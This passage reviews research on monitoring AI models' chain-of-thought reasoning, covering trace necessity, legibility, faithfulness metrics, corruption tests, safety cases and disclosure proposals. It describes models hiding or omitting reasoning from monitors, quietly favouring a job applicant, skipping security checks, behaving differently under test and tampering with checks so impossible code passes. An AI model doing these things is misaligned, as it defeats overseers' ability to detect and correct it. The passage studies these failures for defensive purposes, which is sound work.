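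With a trace, nearly every model decoded nearly every hint, so the models differed almost entirely in how well they did without one. Almost all solved the deduction puzzles without a trace, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b strongly needed one. Most needed a trace for the large products, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Within each kind of hint, difficulty hardly changed accuracy without a trace, so a model that could not multiply long numbers did no better with shorter ones.

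The large products show that a model can need written reasoning even when the task is not deep enough to require it. Only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder after dividing by 4, so 381 × 350 can be replaced by 81 × 50. Most models evidently did not use this shortcut without writing. They did need a trace, but a later model with the same architecture could learn the shortcut and no longer need one.

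Among runs that followed the hint, concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task, and showed little or no correlation with how much the model needed the trace. Dhoot and Hao had expected that models might conceal more where they did not need it. Models often wrote out a calculation they could have done silently, so in those cases their openness must have been a habit. That helps monitoring today, but a model whose training rewards it for avoiding monitors might not be as open.

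### Where the argument can fail

A model may need its written reasoning and still write it in a form that nobody else can read. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes an experiment in which a model had to track coin flips while training penalised long traces. The model began to abbreviate, and readers could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about, even though it still needed the trace to track the coin.

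*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2025)* measures legibility separately from coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains what the reader needs to reproduce the reasoning. Legibility also depends on the reader, since a monitor that can't read French can't use even a perfectly accurate trace in French.

The trace may also contain all the necessary steps but not the reason for taking them. Bürger and colleagues found this in medical diagnoses, where models needed to write out their reasoning but almost never named the patient's sex as an influence. METR's invented dream is another example. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can nudge a model's choices while each written step sounds plausible. It predicts that such nudges can cause some harmful behaviour but cannot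 support complex scheming.

When a model has to write out its reasoning to carry out a harmful plan, a monitor can probably catch the plan if its steps look suspicious in themselves. For example, a model can't easily write out how to get around a security system without a reader noticing. But if a model compares two job applicants at length and leans towards one at every close call, its reasoning may look like an ordinary comparison. The model needs the written reasoning to compare the applicants, but it can favour one without writing down why.

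Some harmful decisions take very few steps. METR's examples are considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a CV and behaving slightly differently during tests. Korbak and colleagues expect more such cases as people entrust AI systems with high-stakes tasks, because one bad decision can then do serious damage. Measuring whether a model needs its trace for the whole task misses this problem, because the relevant measure is how much serial work the harmful part adds. An agent may need thousands of tokens to write a program, yet decide to leave out a security check within a single forward pass.

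Developers can sometimes increase the amount of visible reasoning a model needs to deceive them. For example, METR suggests questioning two copies of a model separately. A model may be able to lie in a single pass, but two copies have to arrive at the same lie, which may require reasoning that a monitor can see.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the range of tasks Astra can do without a trace is "greatly expanded". It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that Astra's no-CoT time horizon may be about ten times as long as before. At most trace lengths, a monitor that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap narrowed for longer traces, and most of it came from Astra writing short or even empty traces that left out the evidence. OpenAI attributes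 this to Astra having both less need and less inclination to write out its reasoning.

In a few tests, Astra's traces were less informative even when they were long. For example, including a patient's opinion about a health question in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent justification. A longer trace therefore restores some of the information a monitor needs but can still omit what influenced the answer.

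OpenAI's risk assessment still relies on necessity. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning. That limit offers less protection as Astra becomes able to do more reasoning without writing. Monitors could also examine activations, though a motive would be harder to find there than a number.

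### Jia and Mu's dilemma

Jia and Mu argue that monitoring has a structural problem on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the model ignores an error in its own reasoning, so they conclude that the trace carries no signal. Monitoring would be easy there but least useful. On hard tasks, where monitoring matters, it would be most difficult because the model follows the error, which spreads before a monitor can intervene.

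Their claim about easy tasks depends on treating recovery from an inserted error as a sign that the model did not use its trace. But Gemma recovered from nearly all inserted errors on GSM8K, although it needed a trace for most of the problems it solved. A monitor that dismissed those traces as unused would have ignored reasoning the model relied on.

Even a trace that the model does not need can be informative. METR's detector, for example, worked almost as well on clues that the models could solve without writing. But the accuracy of such traces depends on the model's habits, so a trace that shows no problem is poor evidence that none exists.

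The dilemma on hard tasks assumes that the monitor is looking for mistakes. A monitor for misconduct is also looking for intent, and a plan to deceive a user may contain no mistakes. If the model follows what it has written, its written plan gives this monitor a good guide to what it will do next.

The claim that errors spread too fast also conflates an error's spread with the harm it causes. An error can spread through the rest of a trace within seconds, but it does no harm outside the trace until the model answers or acts. A developer can hold back each action until a monitor has read the reasoning before it. In their fuller discussion, Jia and Mu say that a monitor can catch errors if it acts before the model commits itself. The delay may be acceptable for a bank transfer but not for every line of a live conversation.

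Jia and Mu's concern is strongest when the false statement comes from outside the model. They mention tool results, retrieved documents and reasoning passed on by other agents. A model that follows such a statement may have no bad intent for a monitor to find, and the monitor may not know that the statement is false. In these cases, the rate at which inserted errors spread directly measures the risk that one bad document would lead to a wrong answer, if the test presents the document as the deployed system would.

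### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions accurately. The definition does not require the trace to be faithful. The OpenAI researchers use three kinds of test:

- An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the model.
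- A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as one that requires a particular theorem. If the model solves it, the monitor should find signs of one of those solutions.
- An outcome-property test uses a task in which the result reveals what the model did. If the program a model was asked to write is impossible, but it passes every automated check, the model must have tampered with something.

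They score a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

On g-mean², a monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. F1, a more familiar measure, combines the share of positives caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how common misconduct is. If a monitor is right about 99% of positive cases and 99% of negative ones, its F1 is 0.99 when half the runs involve misconduct and 0.17 when one in 1,000 does. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. G-mean² can therefore be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but a monitor can score high on it even when most of its flags are false alarms.

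Monitors that saw only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match the abilities of a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computing power in total, and they call this extra computing a monitorability tax. Developers can therefore both measure and increase the share of work that a model does in writing.

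An intervention test measures whether the trace reveals a hint's influence, by adding the hint to the prompt and then questioning a monitor. This differs from a trace corruption test, which measures whether the trace itself influences the answer, by changing the trace and checking the answer. A model could follow every edited line in the second test and still fail to mention the hint in the first.

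### What corruption tests can add to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring (2025)* states that a safety case must include tests of which dangerous things a model can do without its trace, to show that it can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. Corruption tests can't supply that evidence, because a model may follow its trace on a task it could also do without one.

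Inserted errors can help show whether the written plan is the one the model carries out. Suppose an agent is clearing out old files, and its trace lists a folder called "logs" as the next to empty. An experimenter changes this to "cache" and updates the later steps to match. If the agent's next command empties "cache", the written plan controlled the action. If it empties "logs", the agent may have reread its instructions, or something other than the plan may be guiding it. Most published corruption tests change sums or facts, but changing plans would be more useful for monitoring.

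Such a result would still need the usual controls, and it would cover only what the trace contains. A developer would also need evidence that the harmful task requires a trace, that monitors can read it, and that they catch misconduct in practice.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers report on five conditions:

| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
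|---|---|
| The trace exists and is necessary for complex reasoning | Access to raw traces and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| The trace is in readable language | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The trace is faithful | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| The trace adds something to monitoring actions | Difference in performance with and without the trace |

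Davies and Bearman treat corruption tests as tests of faithfulness. They list three ways a trace can be unfaithful and assign a test to each. Giving the model hints can reveal reasoning that it made up after reaching its answer. Rewording the trace can reveal whether the exact wording carries hidden information. Editing or removing the trace can reveal whether it merely accompanies computation that happens elsewhere. They want developers to report the results from before and after the later stages of training, to show whether that training has made the traces less faithful.

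Davies and Bearman checked the latest documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies fully reported how much the trace adds to monitoring, but only partly reported on the other four conditions. The companies' methods differ too much for direct comparison. Outsiders can rarely check the results because they cannot obtain the raw traces.

The evidence can also go out of date as models change. Dhoot and Hao conclude that a safety case based on necessity can apply only to a particular model, because two models of similar quality can need their traces for different tasks. Tests can stop working too. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic document reporting that Claude Opus 4 used hints so rarely that the company's existing tests had become less informative, though the post defends such tests. A corruption result for Sol would not carry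 over to Astra, which can do more without writing and often writes less.

Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each new model. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would also cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. It asks companies to have outside experts review their evidence about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design greatly increases opaque serial depth. It also suggests comparing growth in no-CoT ability with growth in overall ability. If a new training method raises no-CoT ability much more than past trends predict, it may be moving reasoning out of the trace.

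Neither proposal would stop a company from releasing a less monitorable model. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability, drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. OpenAI said publicly in September 2026 that it would not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.
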